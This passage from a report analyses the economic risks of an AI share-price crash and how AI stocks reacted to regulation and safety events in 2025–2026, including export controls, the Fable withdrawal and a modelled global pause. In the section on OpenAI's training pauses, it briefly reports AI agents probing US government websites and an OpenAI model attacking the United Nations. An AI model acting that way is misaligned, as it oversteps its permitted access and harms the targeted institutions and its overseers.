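The five hyperscalers planned to spend about $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, more than 2% of US output. Halving that would cut orders by $350 billion. The direct loss to US output would be smaller because much of the equipment is imported. If imports account for half the spending, US output would fall by about $175 billion, or 0.6%, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea would lose the rest of the orders.

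Economic growth would slow even if the companies did not cut their spending. That spending rose by roughly $290 billion between 2025 and 2026, which added to growth in 2026. If it stayed at $700 billion in 2027, it would add nothing to growth that year. Construction, electricity and memory chips would become cheaper for other buyers, which would offset some of the loss, but workers and suppliers would need time to find other work.

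The suppliers at risk include companies that few people think of as AI firms. Brady (2026) reports in *The stock market faces a worrying scenario* that Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery and generators, lost about 28% of its share value in the month to 20 November because so much of its growth comes from data centres. Brady adds that Nvidia's deals with neoclouds depend on those customers finding finance, and that Nvidia backs some of the deals. A lower Nvidia share price could therefore make its customers' projects harder to fund.

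### Dearer credit

A credit spread is the extra interest a company pays above the rate on a safe government bond. If spreads rise by 350 basis points (3.5 percentage points), a firm renewing $100 million of loans pays $3.5 million more a year, even if it has nothing to do with AI. Some firms would then hire fewer people or drop plans to expand.

Trouble at AI borrowers could raise other companies' borrowing costs because the same funds lend to both. A fund facing losses and withdrawals sells whatever it can, which is often the debt of sound companies. The Bank of England reported in July that several private credit funds open to individual investors were already limiting withdrawals.

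Credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default, give an early indication of the effects. On 5 November, the yearly cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years reached a record 1,267.9 basis points, or about $1.27 million for every $10 million insured, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). If lenders expect to recover 40% after a default, this price implies a roughly 21% chance of default each year (12.7% ÷ 0.6). The true chance is probably lower because sellers also charge for bearing risk. The cost of insuring Intel's debt also reached a record, but it was only 149.7 basis points.

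### Forced selling by funds that borrow

Investors who borrowed to buy shares often cannot wait for prices to recover, as those who own shares outright can. Suppose a hedge fund, a lightly regulated fund for wealthy and institutional investors, has $20 of its own money and borrows $80 to hold $100 of shares. If prices fall by 10%, the shares are worth $90 and the fund's own money shrinks to $10. To return to $4 of debt for every $1 of its own money, the fund must cut its holding to $50 by selling $40 of shares, after a loss of only $10. Those sales push prices down further and force other indebted funds to sell.

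Hedge funds borrow through banks' prime brokerage departments. In July the Bank of England reported that prime brokerage balances were at a record, about 40% higher than a year earlier, and that the funds' positions had become more concentrated in areas such as semiconductors. If a fund's shares fall so fast that selling them no longer covers the loan, the bank can lose money too.

Leveraged exchange-traded funds (ETFs) sell by formula. An ETF is a fund whose own shares trade on an exchange, and a leveraged one promises a multiple of an index's or a company's daily return. A fund that promises double and has $100 of investors' money holds $200 of shares. After a 10% fall the shares are worth $180 and the investors' money is down to $80. The fund now needs only $160 of shares, so it sells $20, usually near the close of trading. After a 10% rise it buys $20. In general, the fund trades

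L × (L − 1) × r × A

where L is the multiple, r the day's return and A the investors' money. A fund that promises triple returns must trade three times as much as one that promises double.

US leveraged share ETFs held about $200 billion in mid-2026, against $15 trillion in ordinary share ETFs. If the $200 billion were all investors' money in funds designed to double daily share returns, a 5% fall in share prices would make the funds sell $20 billion of shares in a day. Those sales would be small relative to the whole market, but they would be concentrated in the AI shares that many of these funds hold. The Bank compares the build-up with the months before August 2024, when Japan's Nikkei index fell 12% in a day and regained most of the loss the next.

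### Government bond markets

Investors normally buy government bonds when shares fall. That lowers the interest rate, or yield, on the bonds and makes mortgages and company loans cheaper, which offsets part of the damage.

AI complicates this because governments' own finances now rest partly on hopes for it. A government's debt grows relative to the economy when the interest rate on it exceeds economic growth. Roughly,

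change in debt ratio = (r − g) × debt ratio + new borrowing before interest

where r is the average interest rate and g is growth, both before adjusting for inflation. For a country whose debt equals its yearly output, growth of 4% instead of 5% adds one percentage point to the ratio every year. The Bank of England warned in July that investors who lowered their hopes for AI might also mark down the bonds of heavily indebted governments, especially where growth depends on AI.

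Funds can also spread stress from one market to the other. The Bank's governor, Bailey (2026), said in *Financial Stability Report Press Conference* that hedge funds cut their net borrowing against UK government bonds by around 40% between December 2025 and mid-April 2026, mostly in the five weeks after war began in the Middle East. Their sales pushed yields up further, although the market kept working. A fund that had lost heavily on AI shares might similarly sell government bonds to raise cash, just when other investors wanted to hold them for safety.

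### What the published scenarios assume

The Bank of England's July report contains the most detailed scenario. It begins in the United States, where investors decide that AI will raise productivity and profits by less than they had thought. US shares fall by 45% over six quarters, corporate credit spreads rise by 350 basis points, and the dollar stays weaker. UK output ends up 2.2 percentage points lower. About 36% of that loss comes through share prices, 50% through credit spreads, and the rest through other channels.

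A 45% fall in the whole market requires large losses outside AI. If AI-linked firms make up half the market and lose 65%, the other half must lose 25%. The fall in this scenario is nearly as large as the 49% fall of 2000 to 2002 but takes about half as long.

UK banks would withstand a large fall in AI share prices. The Bank of England's 2025 stress test found that they could keep lending through a worse shock, in which UK output fell 5% and house prices fell 28%. The Bank concluded that a share-price fall alone would be unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly. UK share indexes contain few AI companies, and the stock of AI debt was still modest at the start of 2026. "Financial stability" here means that banks and markets keep working, which they can do even in a recession.

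The Bank attached caveats to this judgement. Indebted funds and crowded positions could deepen the fall. AI debt is growing quickly, so losses to lenders would be larger in 2028 than in 2026. The scenario also assumes that the British and American government bond markets keep functioning normally, although their response is the hardest part to predict. The Bank wrote that the consequences "could have been more significant" if they had not.

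Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist who was the IMF's second most senior official until August 2025, published the best-known American estimate in The Economist in October 2025. She estimated that a crash as severe as that of 2000 would cost American households over $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. It would cut consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points and economic growth by about 2 points. Since Americans consume around $20 trillion a year, this implies a wealth effect of about 3.5 cents per dollar of lost wealth, near the bottom of the published range. The IMF's January 2026 outlook considered a milder case.

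| Estimate | Shock | Main channels counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopinath, October 2025 | Fall on the scale of 2000; US households lose over $20 trillion | Household spending | US growth about 2 points lower |
| IMF, January 2026 | Moderate fall in AI shares, tighter credit, weaker productivity gains | Investment, spending and credit | World growth about 0.4 points lower in 2026 |
| Bank of England, July 2026 | US shares down 45%, spreads up 350 basis points, weaker dollar | Share prices and credit | UK output 2.2 points lower |

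Gopinath and the Bank reach similar estimates for different reasons. Gopinath looked at the United States, whose households own most of the shares, and left out investment and credit. By the arithmetic above, adding a halving of hyperscaler investment would bring the American loss to about 2.6 points before any rise in credit spreads. The Bank looked at Britain, which has much less AI in its own market and where more expensive credit causes most of the loss. Without the rise in spreads, Britain's loss in the Bank's scenario would be only about 1.1 points, if the channels simply add up. The IMF's estimate is lower mainly because its shock is smaller and because a world average includes many countries with little at stake in AI.

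The Federal Reserve and the ECB assessed banks' exposure to AI firms. These assessments help show how likely it is that losses would spread through lenders, which a scenario like the Bank's has to assume.

### Is it more like 2000 or 2008?

Ramzanali's Vanderbilt paper distinguishes a sectoral bust, which mostly hurts one industry and its investors, from a crash of the whole economy. The last two large crashes in America fit the two types well.

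Between March 2000 and October 2002 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell by 78% and the S&P 500 by 49%. The recession of 2001 lasted eight months and output fell by less than half a per cent, but unemployment rose from 3.9% at the end of 2000 to 6.3% in mid-2003. Telephone companies that had borrowed to lay cable went bankrupt, but the big banks absorbed the losses. The Federal Reserve also cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, and house prices kept rising, so many families who lost money on shares gained on their homes.

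In the 2008 financial crisis, losses fell on people and institutions that had borrowed. A family that buys a house with a 10% deposit and a mortgage loses its whole stake if the price falls by 10%. Banks held securities backed by such mortgages and had funded them with short-term loans that lenders stopped renewing. US output fell by about 4%, and unemployment reached 10%.

By that test, an AI crash looks more like 2000 than 2008. Most owners of Nvidia shares have not borrowed to buy them, and a pension fund whose shares halve in value does not owe more as a result. Public debt for advanced computing was a little over $1.1 trillion in October 2026, whereas Americans owed about $11 trillion on their homes in 2008.

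Three things that softened the 2000 crash look weaker now, though. The US stock market is worth more than twice the country's yearly output, compared with about one and a half times in 2000, so the same percentage fall would cut household spending more. The Federal Reserve was expected to raise interest rates in December 2026 because inflation was too high, and it would have to reverse course to help. Private lenders now hold much of the debt on terms that outsiders cannot see, and a similar lack of transparency helped turn mortgage losses into a panic in 2008. The ECB has drawn parallels with both 2000 and 2008. On present figures, a bust in the AI sector with a sizeable recession seems more likely than a repeat of 2008, which would need much more debt than there is now or a failure in government bond markets.

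### Are AI shares overvalued?

These scenarios all assume that AI share prices may be too high. One argument that the prices are justified is how fast revenue has grown. OpenAI's annualised revenue, its latest month multiplied by twelve, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). At the end of 2025 it was a little over $20 billion. Few companies of that size have more than doubled their revenue in eleven months.

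Chip makers' profits are also large. Nvidia earned about $120 billion in the financial year to January 2026, on sales that had grown by about 65%. At its value of close to $4 trillion on 23 November, investors were paying some 33 times those earnings. That was much less than in March 2000, when they paid well over 100 times earnings for Cisco, which sold the equipment that ran the internet. Cisco's shares then fell by almost 90%, even though its technology succeeded. The Bank of England attributes part of the rise in AI shares during the first half of 2026 to good earnings news, although the rise was large, with the main index of chip stocks up 97% over that period.

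Sceptics have good reason to question the industry's profits. If Microsoft buys $6 billion of chips that cost Nvidia $1.5 billion to make, Nvidia reports a $4.5 billion profit at once, while Microsoft spreads its cost over six years and reports only $1 billion in the first. Their combined profit rises by $3.5 billion that year, even if no customer has yet paid for any AI service. As long as spending keeps growing, the industry's profits are higher than its customers' payments would support. When spending stops growing, chip sales level off, but buyers must still report the costs of their earlier purchases.

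OpenAI's figures are also mixed. Xinhua reported that the $50 billion was roughly unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal target for the quarter, after a muted response to its GPT-6.2 model. Two months is a short time, and customers may have moved to a rival such as Anthropic, so the industry as a whole may have lost nothing. But OpenAI's contracts for computing assume rapid growth.

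A small change in expected growth is enough to move prices a long way. A simple formula for the value of a share is

P = D / (r − g)

where D is next year's payment to shareholders, r the yearly return investors demand, and g the rate at which payments grow for ever. If D is $1, r is 9% and g is 6%, the share is worth $33. If investors come to expect growth of 5%, it is worth $25, a fall of a quarter, although the company's profits today are exactly what they were. A rise in r from 9% to 10% does the same, and interest rates had been rising through 2026. Whether AI shares are overvalued is therefore mostly a question about growth many years ahead, which nobody can settle from this year's accounts.

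The rest of the US stock market is expensive too. The Bank measures this with the excess CAPE yield, which is companies' average earnings over ten years divided by their share price, minus the interest rate on safe bonds after inflation. A low yield means that investors get little extra for holding shares instead of bonds. In mid-2026, the yield for the S&P 500 was approaching its lowest level since the dot-com bubble. Without the top 30 AI stocks, it was still around its lowest since 2007.

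### The autumn 2026 fall

The Nasdaq Composite reached a record on 6 October 2026 and then fell about 18% in just over six weeks. The S&P 500 lost more than 11% from its October high. The largest daily moves had quite different causes.

| Date | Nasdaq Composite | Nvidia | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | −5.5% | −9% | Democrats' midterm victory raises fears for data-centre construction |
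| 20 November | −5.3% | −14% | Reports that the US securities regulator is examining Nvidia's accounting |
| 23 November | +6.5% | +31% | Nvidia's board reinstates Jensen Huang as chief executive |
| 4 December | −2.4% | −8% | Flat OpenAI revenue; reports that Nvidia will miss a filing deadline |

Most reports on 5 November named the election as the trigger for the fall. Compton (2026) reported in *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies in many industries, was down by more than 1,800 points, or roughly 3.5%. Analysts quoted by The Straits Times thought investors were mainly worried about delays to data centres, and UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten around 30% of the US data-centre capacity due in 2028. Four days later, shares regained most of the previous week's losses as oil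 prices fell, according to the Associated Press's *US stocks rally and recover most of last week's losses* (2026).

Nvidia then faced a board investigation into Huang, a report that billions of dollars' worth of chips had reached China, and high inflation figures, all within a few days, according to *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (Ehsan, 2026). In the week to 20 November the company lost 23% of its market value, or about $900 billion, which *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008* (Phillips, 2026) reports as the largest weekly loss on record. Phillips adds that the shares fell 81% in the year after the regulator last examined Nvidia's accounts, in 2002. Most technology shares were collapsing then, so this is weak evidence about 2026.

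By 20 November the trouble at one company had spread to the wider market. Ten of the S&P 500's 11 sectors fell that day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026), and the technology sector lost 7.1%. Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value over the week, according to Morningstar. If Americans owned four fifths of that and the loss had persisted, a wealth effect of 3 cents on the dollar would have cut their spending by around $100 billion a year, or 0.3% of output. But shares recovered half of the week's losses the following Monday, when Huang returned, according to Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026). Another drop in AI shares on 4 December wiped out that week's gain, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), and left the Nasdaq about 12%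 below its record and the S&P 500 6% or 7% below its own.

The stress spread to companies that borrow to build data centres. By 5 November the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius had each lost at least half their value in a month. Shares in Japan and South Korea also fell. The Bank of England found in its November report that the weaknesses it had warned about had made some market moves larger, and Morningstar listed hedge funds cutting their borrowing as one cause. So the forced selling described above happened, though on a scale that markets could absorb.

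The Bank judged that spillovers to other markets were limited and that the UK financial system was resilient. The strongest AI companies could still raise money. Anthropic raised its $81 billion on 19 November, in the middle of Nvidia's worst week. The next day, shares in Walmart and in companies selling everyday household goods rose. The University of Michigan's index of American consumer sentiment rose from 48 to 51.5 in November. Business activity was still growing, though at its slowest pace in four months, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026).

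The jobs figures were worse. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 85,000, and unemployment fell to 4% mainly because people left the workforce. It would be wrong to blame AI shares for this, because the official survey covers the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, before the worst week, and spending takes much longer than that to respond to changes in wealth. Construction was one of the few strong areas, so there was no sign yet of cancelled data centres.

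The least comforting evidence came from government bonds. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) treated the week of the election as a natural experiment. Some investors had blamed hyperscalers' borrowing for the rise in long-term US interest rates. If they were right, Brooks reasoned, those rates should have fallen when investors began to doubt the AI build-out. Yields on two-year and ten-year bonds fell a little, but the rate that markets expected for ten-year loans starting ten years later did not. He concluded that large government deficits were keeping long-term rates high.

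The test is weaker than he suggests, because although share prices fell that week, no hyperscaler had cut its borrowing plans, and demand for loans may not have changed. The Bank of England still thinks that AI investment may be adding to upward pressure on global interest rates. Under either explanation, borrowers would get little relief when shares fall.

A later and sharper fall in shares did send some money into bonds. On 20 November the ten-year yield dropped by as much as 0.14 percentage points, to 4.91%. By 4 December it was back at 5.02%, even after a day when investors bought bonds for safety. Brady reported that mortgage rates stayed above 7.3% and that America's trading partners had bought 60% less US government debt in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier. In 2001, falling interest rates helped limit the damage from a technology crash. In the autumn of 2026, rates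 barely fell when shares dropped by a quarter of what the Bank's scenario assumes.

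## How do AI share prices respond to regulation and safety events?

The Nasdaq's worst day of autumn 2026 came two days after an election that raised fears for data-centre construction. Investors evidently believe that governments can hurt AI firms. But share prices move every day for many reasons, so nobody can tell from the size of a fall alone how much of it any one decision caused. Economists try to isolate a decision's effect with an event study, which compares how a share moved with how it would probably have moved on an ordinary day.

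### How an event study works

The researcher takes about a year of daily returns from before the event and fits a straight line between the company's returns and the market's. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) ends that year two days before the event, while *The Price of Permission* (2026) stops 30 trading days before it, which keeps early rumours out of the estimate. The line gives an expected return for each day, and the abnormal return is whatever is left over:

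AR = R − (α + β × M)

where R is the share's return on the day and M is the market's. α is what the share usually gains on a day when the market doesn't move, and β is how many per cent it usually moves when the market moves by 1%. Adding up the abnormal returns for a few days gives the cumulative abnormal return.

The fall in AI shares after DeepSeek's release is a convenient example, although the shock came from a competitor, not a regulator. On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia fell 17% and lost $589 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Suppose Nvidia's α was 0.1% and its β was 2, a plausible figure for the period.

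| Day | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | −17.0% | −1.5% | −2.9% | −14.1% |
| 28 January | +8.9% | +0.9% | +1.9% | +7.0% |
| 29 January | −4.1% | −0.5% | −0.9% | −3.2% |
| Total | | | | −10.3% |

The shares recovered half of the first day's abnormal loss on the second day, so the measured loss depends a good deal on how many days the researcher counts.

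The arithmetic of an event study cannot show why a return was abnormal. *Improving Regression-based Event Study Analysis Using a Topological Machine-learning Method* (2019) makes this criticism and adds that false findings become more likely when prices swing widely. Prices swung very widely in autumn 2026. Nvidia fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November and the S&P 500 fell 11.6%, according to a chart in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). At a β of 2, the market's fall explains about 23 points of Nvidia's. The other 24 or so could reflect the company's own troubles, a higher β, or a policy announcement, and the calculation cannot separate these.

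A different error occurs when investors anticipate a law. Suppose a law would cut a company's value by 10% and investors think it has a 70% chance of passing. The price will have fallen by about 7% before the vote, and passing the law will take off only the remaining 3%. A researcher who measures only the price change on the day of the vote will report less than a third of the true effect.

The effect of a single event is also hard to distinguish from chance. If Nvidia's abnormal return typically differs from zero by 2.5% in a day, it will typically differ by about 4.3% over three days (2.5 × √3), and only a move of roughly twice that size would be distinguishable from chance. Averaging many events reduces this problem because the chance movements largely cancel out. With 120 separate events of the same kind, an average effect of 0.8% would be detectable. But one law that affects 120 companies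 on the same day is much closer to one event than to 120, because the companies' share prices tend to move together.

The method measures each share against the whole market, but AI-linked firms now make up about half of that market, so news about AI also moves the benchmark. Suppose news makes every AI share fall 4% and does not affect other shares. The index then falls 2%. For an AI share with a β of 1.5, the expected fall is 3%, so the abnormal return is only −1%, although the news caused the whole 4% fall. Comparing AI shares with an index that excludes them would avoid this.

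### Export controls

US limits on selling AI chips to China are the best-tested kind of AI regulation, because they apply to listed companies and took effect on known dates. The table uses a β of 2 throughout and ignores α, so its last column is approximate.

| Date | News | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2022 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell its best chips to China | −7.7% | +0.3% | −8.3% |
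| 17 October 2023 | The US extends the controls to weaker chips | −4.7% | 0.0% | −4.7% |
| 16 April 2025 | The US restricts the H20, a chip designed for China | −6.9% | −2.2% | −2.5% |
| 15 July 2025 | Nvidia expects to sell the H20 again | +4.0% | −0.4% | +4.8% |

In 2022 Nvidia warned that the new rule put about $400 million of quarterly sales at risk, some 7% of the total it expected, and its shares fell by about the same proportion. Investors seem to have marked the shares down roughly in line with the sales at risk. The fall in April 2025 is harder to interpret. Nvidia lost almost $190 billion in value, far more than the $5.5 billion it expected to write off, but tariffs were pulling down the whole market that day, and the loss beyond what the market's fall would explain was nearer $70 billion. Neither fall hurt Nvidia's shareholders for long. The company was worth about $350 billion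 after the first and close to $4 trillion in November 2026.

Doubts about enforcement can also move prices. On 19 November 2026 a short seller, a firm that profits when a share falls, alleged that the chip maker AMD's products had reached companies on a US blacklist. AMD replied that it complies with US law, but its shares closed down more than 7%. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic was supposed to save the AI trade. What went wrong?* (2026) reported that a congressional committee had also released documents showing official approval for the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to Chinese companies, which made stricter controls look more likely. The S&P 500 fell 2% that day, so at a β of 2 the market accounts for 4 points of AMD's fall and a little over 3 points were specific to the company.

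### The Fable withdrawal

On Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable, which many people considered the most capable publicly available AI model. The federal government had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic cut off everyone, Americans included, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying, according to GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions*.

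Share prices hardly reacted when a government in effect switched off Fable, a leading product of the industry that was holding up the stock market. *AI's TACO Trade* (Hall, 2026) reports that Broadcom, Alphabet and Amazon, all tied to Anthropic by investments or supply contracts, rose in the first full trading session afterwards. Anthropic had no listed shares yet, but a contract on its future valuation, traded on the exchange Hyperliquid, fell by about 3.7%. Traders on Kalshi, a market for bets on events, gave Fable about a 58% chance of returning before 1 July and about a 74% chance of returning by 10 July. Another Kalshi market, on when a lab would announce human-level AI, moved by 5 percentage points for April 2027 and by a further 5 for October 2027.

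Hall suggests that investors may have accepted the rule, or even wanted tighter control of a risky product, but he thinks it likelier that they did not believe President Trump would keep it in place. He calls this a second-order version of the "TACO trade" (Trump Always Chickens Out). In the original trade, investors buy after a presidential announcement has pushed prices down because they expect him to reverse it. In the second-order version, they expect the reversal so confidently that prices do not fall.

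The expected loss is the chance that the restriction lasts multiplied by the loss if it does, so a small fall in prices could reflect either a low chance or a small loss. The Kalshi odds imply a 26% chance that Fable would still be unavailable after 10 July. If the whole 3.7% fall on Hyperliquid reflected that possibility, traders thought a lasting ban would reduce Anthropic's value by about 14% (3.7 ÷ 0.26). This is a rough figure from a thin market, but a 14% loss is not negligible, and it supports Hall's view for Anthropic itself.

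L may have been small for the other AI firms. Customers who lost Fable could switch to OpenAI, and would then use much the same chips in much the same data centres. Hall accepts this possibility but points out how many suppliers depend on Anthropic. He also concedes that the test is imperfect, because the market was rallying on news of a US–Iranian deal to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. SpaceX's record listing also took place on the day of the withdrawal. Fable did come back, and Anthropic now sells later versions, so investors who expected a temporary ban were right. But investors who thought the ban was harmless would also have kept their shares.

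### OpenAI's pauses and the call for a slowdown

OpenAI twice paused model training in 2026 for safety reasons. On 18 August, Deutscher (2026) reported the first pause in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*. Condon (2026) of the Associated Press, in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates it to July, which would mean investors learned of it weeks late. OpenAI has no listed shares, so an event study would have to look for an effect on the shares of partners such as Microsoft, for which a pause in some of one lab's training runs matters little.

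On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a deliberate worldwide slowdown in AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. This was a much better test of how share prices respond, because nobody had expected it and the markets were closed, so the whole reaction came on Monday.

The S&P 500 lost 0.5% and the Nasdaq Composite 0.6%. *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) reported that Nvidia fell 3.4%, or about 2.4% after adjusting for the market, and that more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell. AMD lost 4%, Micron about 5%, and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML 6%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). South Korea's KOSPI index, which depends on two memory-chip makers, dropped 3.3%.

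The companies that buy the chips did better. On Monday morning, while the main index of chip shares was down almost 6%, Alphabet was up nearly 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4% (Roytburg, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, 2026). By the close, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta had gained 2.8%, while the technology sector had lost 1.7% (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings*, 2026).

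Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. If AI stops improving quickly, he said, the hyperscalers can stop building data centres and keep earning from the ones they have, while Nvidia loses its customers. On the forecasts above, the five hyperscalers would have had about $50 billion left in 2026 after spending $700 billion, and halving that spending would leave them $400 billion. Luria's account is too simple, though, because the companies have already committed to trillions of dollars in leases and purchases that they cannot easily cancel.

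Other analysts doubted that the news should affect share prices. Luria himself noted that no lab had announced a moratorium. Dan Ives, another technology analyst, thought rivals would use the time to catch up. Bernstein, a research firm, argued that a slowdown is not a pause and that most demand for AI chips comes from running existing models, according to Caixin's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026). Trump called the warnings a hoax. As with Fable, a small reaction may mean only that investors did not believe a slowdown would happen.

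Other bad news also came out that Monday. Oil rose above $105 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that week at 88%. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7% in Tokyo, but Altman had also said that OpenAI would probably not list its shares until 2027, which would delay SoftBank's chance to sell. Either piece of news could explain the fall.

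The market's reaction to OpenAI's second pause is even harder to interpret. On Friday 25 September, the company disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites. Hours later it said it had paused training of its latest models, though it later dated the pause from 20 September. Shares fell the following Monday, and Dittman (2026), in *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI*, linked the fall both to the war between the US and Iran and to an attack by an OpenAI model on the United Nations. Trump had meanwhile ruled out "putting on brakes", which should have reassured anyone worried about regulation.

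### Studies of AI laws and AI incidents

The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive AI law, has received the most careful study. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an IMF working paper, examines stock returns in the days around the European Commission's proposal of the law in April 2021. Companies that both did more business in the EU and were hiring AI staff faster earned higher abnormal returns than others. The proposed explanation is that experience with EU rules is valuable when new rules arrive. The effect was stronger for companies working on AI uses that the law treats as high-risk, even though they might have been expected to suffer most.

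The finding comes from comparing companies with one another, so it cannot show whether the proposal raised or lowered the value of AI firms as a group. It also predates ChatGPT, and the Commission's proposal had no rules for the general-purpose models that frontier labs now sell. Still, it is evidence that investors do not treat every AI rule as purely a cost.

An event study of 526 AI announcements by large European companies between 2015 and 2024 found an average abnormal return of −0.176% over three days, equivalent to a €176 million loss for a company worth €100 billion. Returns were no different for announcements that mentioned EU rules such as the AI Act. Early reactions to regulation can fade. Investors responded favourably when the EU announced its Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms, but less so once the platforms began to comply.

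No published event study appears to cover California's AI safety bills, and their effect on share prices would be difficult to study. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter bill, SB 1047, on a Sunday in September 2024, and Nvidia closed almost unchanged the next day. The veto of a costly bill should have raised the price. But the bill placed its duties on developers of very large models, and two of the main ones, OpenAI and Anthropic, had no listed shares. Fortune (2024) also reported that late amendments had limited penalties to cases in which a model harmed the public, which gave investors less reason to welcome the veto. A year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Nvidia rose 2.6% the following day.

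Studies of AI accidents consistently find losses, but they mostly cover ordinary companies that use AI, not the labs that build it. The largest figure, an average abnormal loss of 21.04%, comes from *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024), which looked at only five US firms. In a sample that small, one firm losing 85% would account for 17 of the 21 points. The loss for the financial industry as a whole was 0.13% over three days. A larger study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies also found falls in value, which were bigger at small companies and in more recent years. For comparison, companies affected by cyber incidents of all kinds lost about 0.89%, according to one set of careful estimates.

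Share prices also respond to AI's progress, though not always when the news comes out. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares companies whose shares move closely with AI with companies whose shares do not. The AI-linked shares gained more around releases of major models by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but much of their advantage built up gradually between releases. An event study would also miss a gradual loss from regulation. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) found that news about AI agents in February 2026 hurt mainly the companies whose revenue the agents threatened. But trading volume also roughly doubled in the comparison group, which suggests that something else affected the market that day.

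### A two-year global pause

Every regulatory or safety event so far was partial, temporary or doubtful, and no government has stopped AI development altogether, so estimates of what that would do to share prices have to come from models. Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes about AI, built one to judge his own holdings and to predict how strongly people would oppose a pause. In his scenario, governments decide in late 2027 that AI is slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. From the start of 2028, an international agency restricts large data centres for two years. Spending on training falls by 90% and progress slows to a fifth of its normal speed, though cheaper computing power leads people to use existing models more. After the pause, regulation holds progress at half the unrestricted rate.

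McCluskey's central estimate is that the S&P 500 would fall 27.8% immediately and be 17.6% lower after a year. His version of the index differs somewhat from the real one because it includes the frontier labs.

| Group | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
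| Frontier labs | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Other companies | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

More than half of the recovery comes from companies outside AI. McCluskey expects investors to overreact at first, partly because some who have borrowed must sell, and then to notice that most businesses are unharmed.

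The results are less sensitive than one might expect. If AI matters less to economic growth than he assumes, and existing models supply most of its value, the immediate fall is 18.9%. If AI drives nearly all growth and depends heavily on new training, the fall is 35.9%. Lengthening the pause from one year to four changes the fall only from 27.5% to 29.6%, so most of it must come from the start of a stricter regime rather than from the length of the pause.

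McCluskey warns that his numbers depend on fairly arbitrary assumptions, but his sensitivity tests leave out the most important one, that without a pause economic growth would rise gradually to 30% a year by 2040. At that rate an economy doubles in under three years, compared with more than twenty at the world economy's recent 3%. Yearly AI revenue in his model reaches $200 trillion by 2040, well above current world output. A pause that prevented this growth would destroy a lot of value on paper only if share prices already reflected it.

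Bond prices suggest that investors do not yet expect the fast growth McCluskey forecasts. Fast growth should raise interest rates, because companies compete for money to invest and people who expect to be much richer see less need to save. McCluskey forecasts rates of about 11% in 2029 without a pause and 7% with one. Yet the US government could borrow for thirty years at 5.38% in September 2026, and a lender who expected 11% from 2029 would not have accepted that. McCluskey responds that he is describing what investors will believe in 2028, after the power of AI has surprised both investors and voters in 2027. He may be right, but if he isn't, share prices will reflect lower growth forecasts and a pause will cancel less growth.

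The step from lost revenue to share prices is also weak. The model implies that the AI sector would lose $840 trillion in value, more than eleven times the value of the whole index, but it predicts a fall of $20 trillion. The prediction must therefore depend on a judgement about how much of that loss investors would count. The model could also underestimate the fall. McCluskey assumes that shares are reasonably priced before the pause, and if they were overvalued, a pause might set off a fall closer to the 45% in the Bank of England's scenario.

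Share prices on the Monday after Amodei's appeal provide a partial check on the model. If a pause would cut share prices by 27.8%, and the S&P 500's 0.5% fall came entirely from fear of one, investors raised their estimate of its probability by less than 2 percentage points. Nvidia's abnormal fall of 2.4%, divided by McCluskey's 56.2% loss for chip makers, implies a rise of about 4 points. Those figures are compatible. But most of the hyperscalers rose, which is a problem for the model because it has them losing a third of their value in a pause. Perhaps investors had in mind a mild slowdown that would save the hyperscalers money, and would have sold their shares too if they had expected an enforced pause.

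### The cost of testing and disclosure rules

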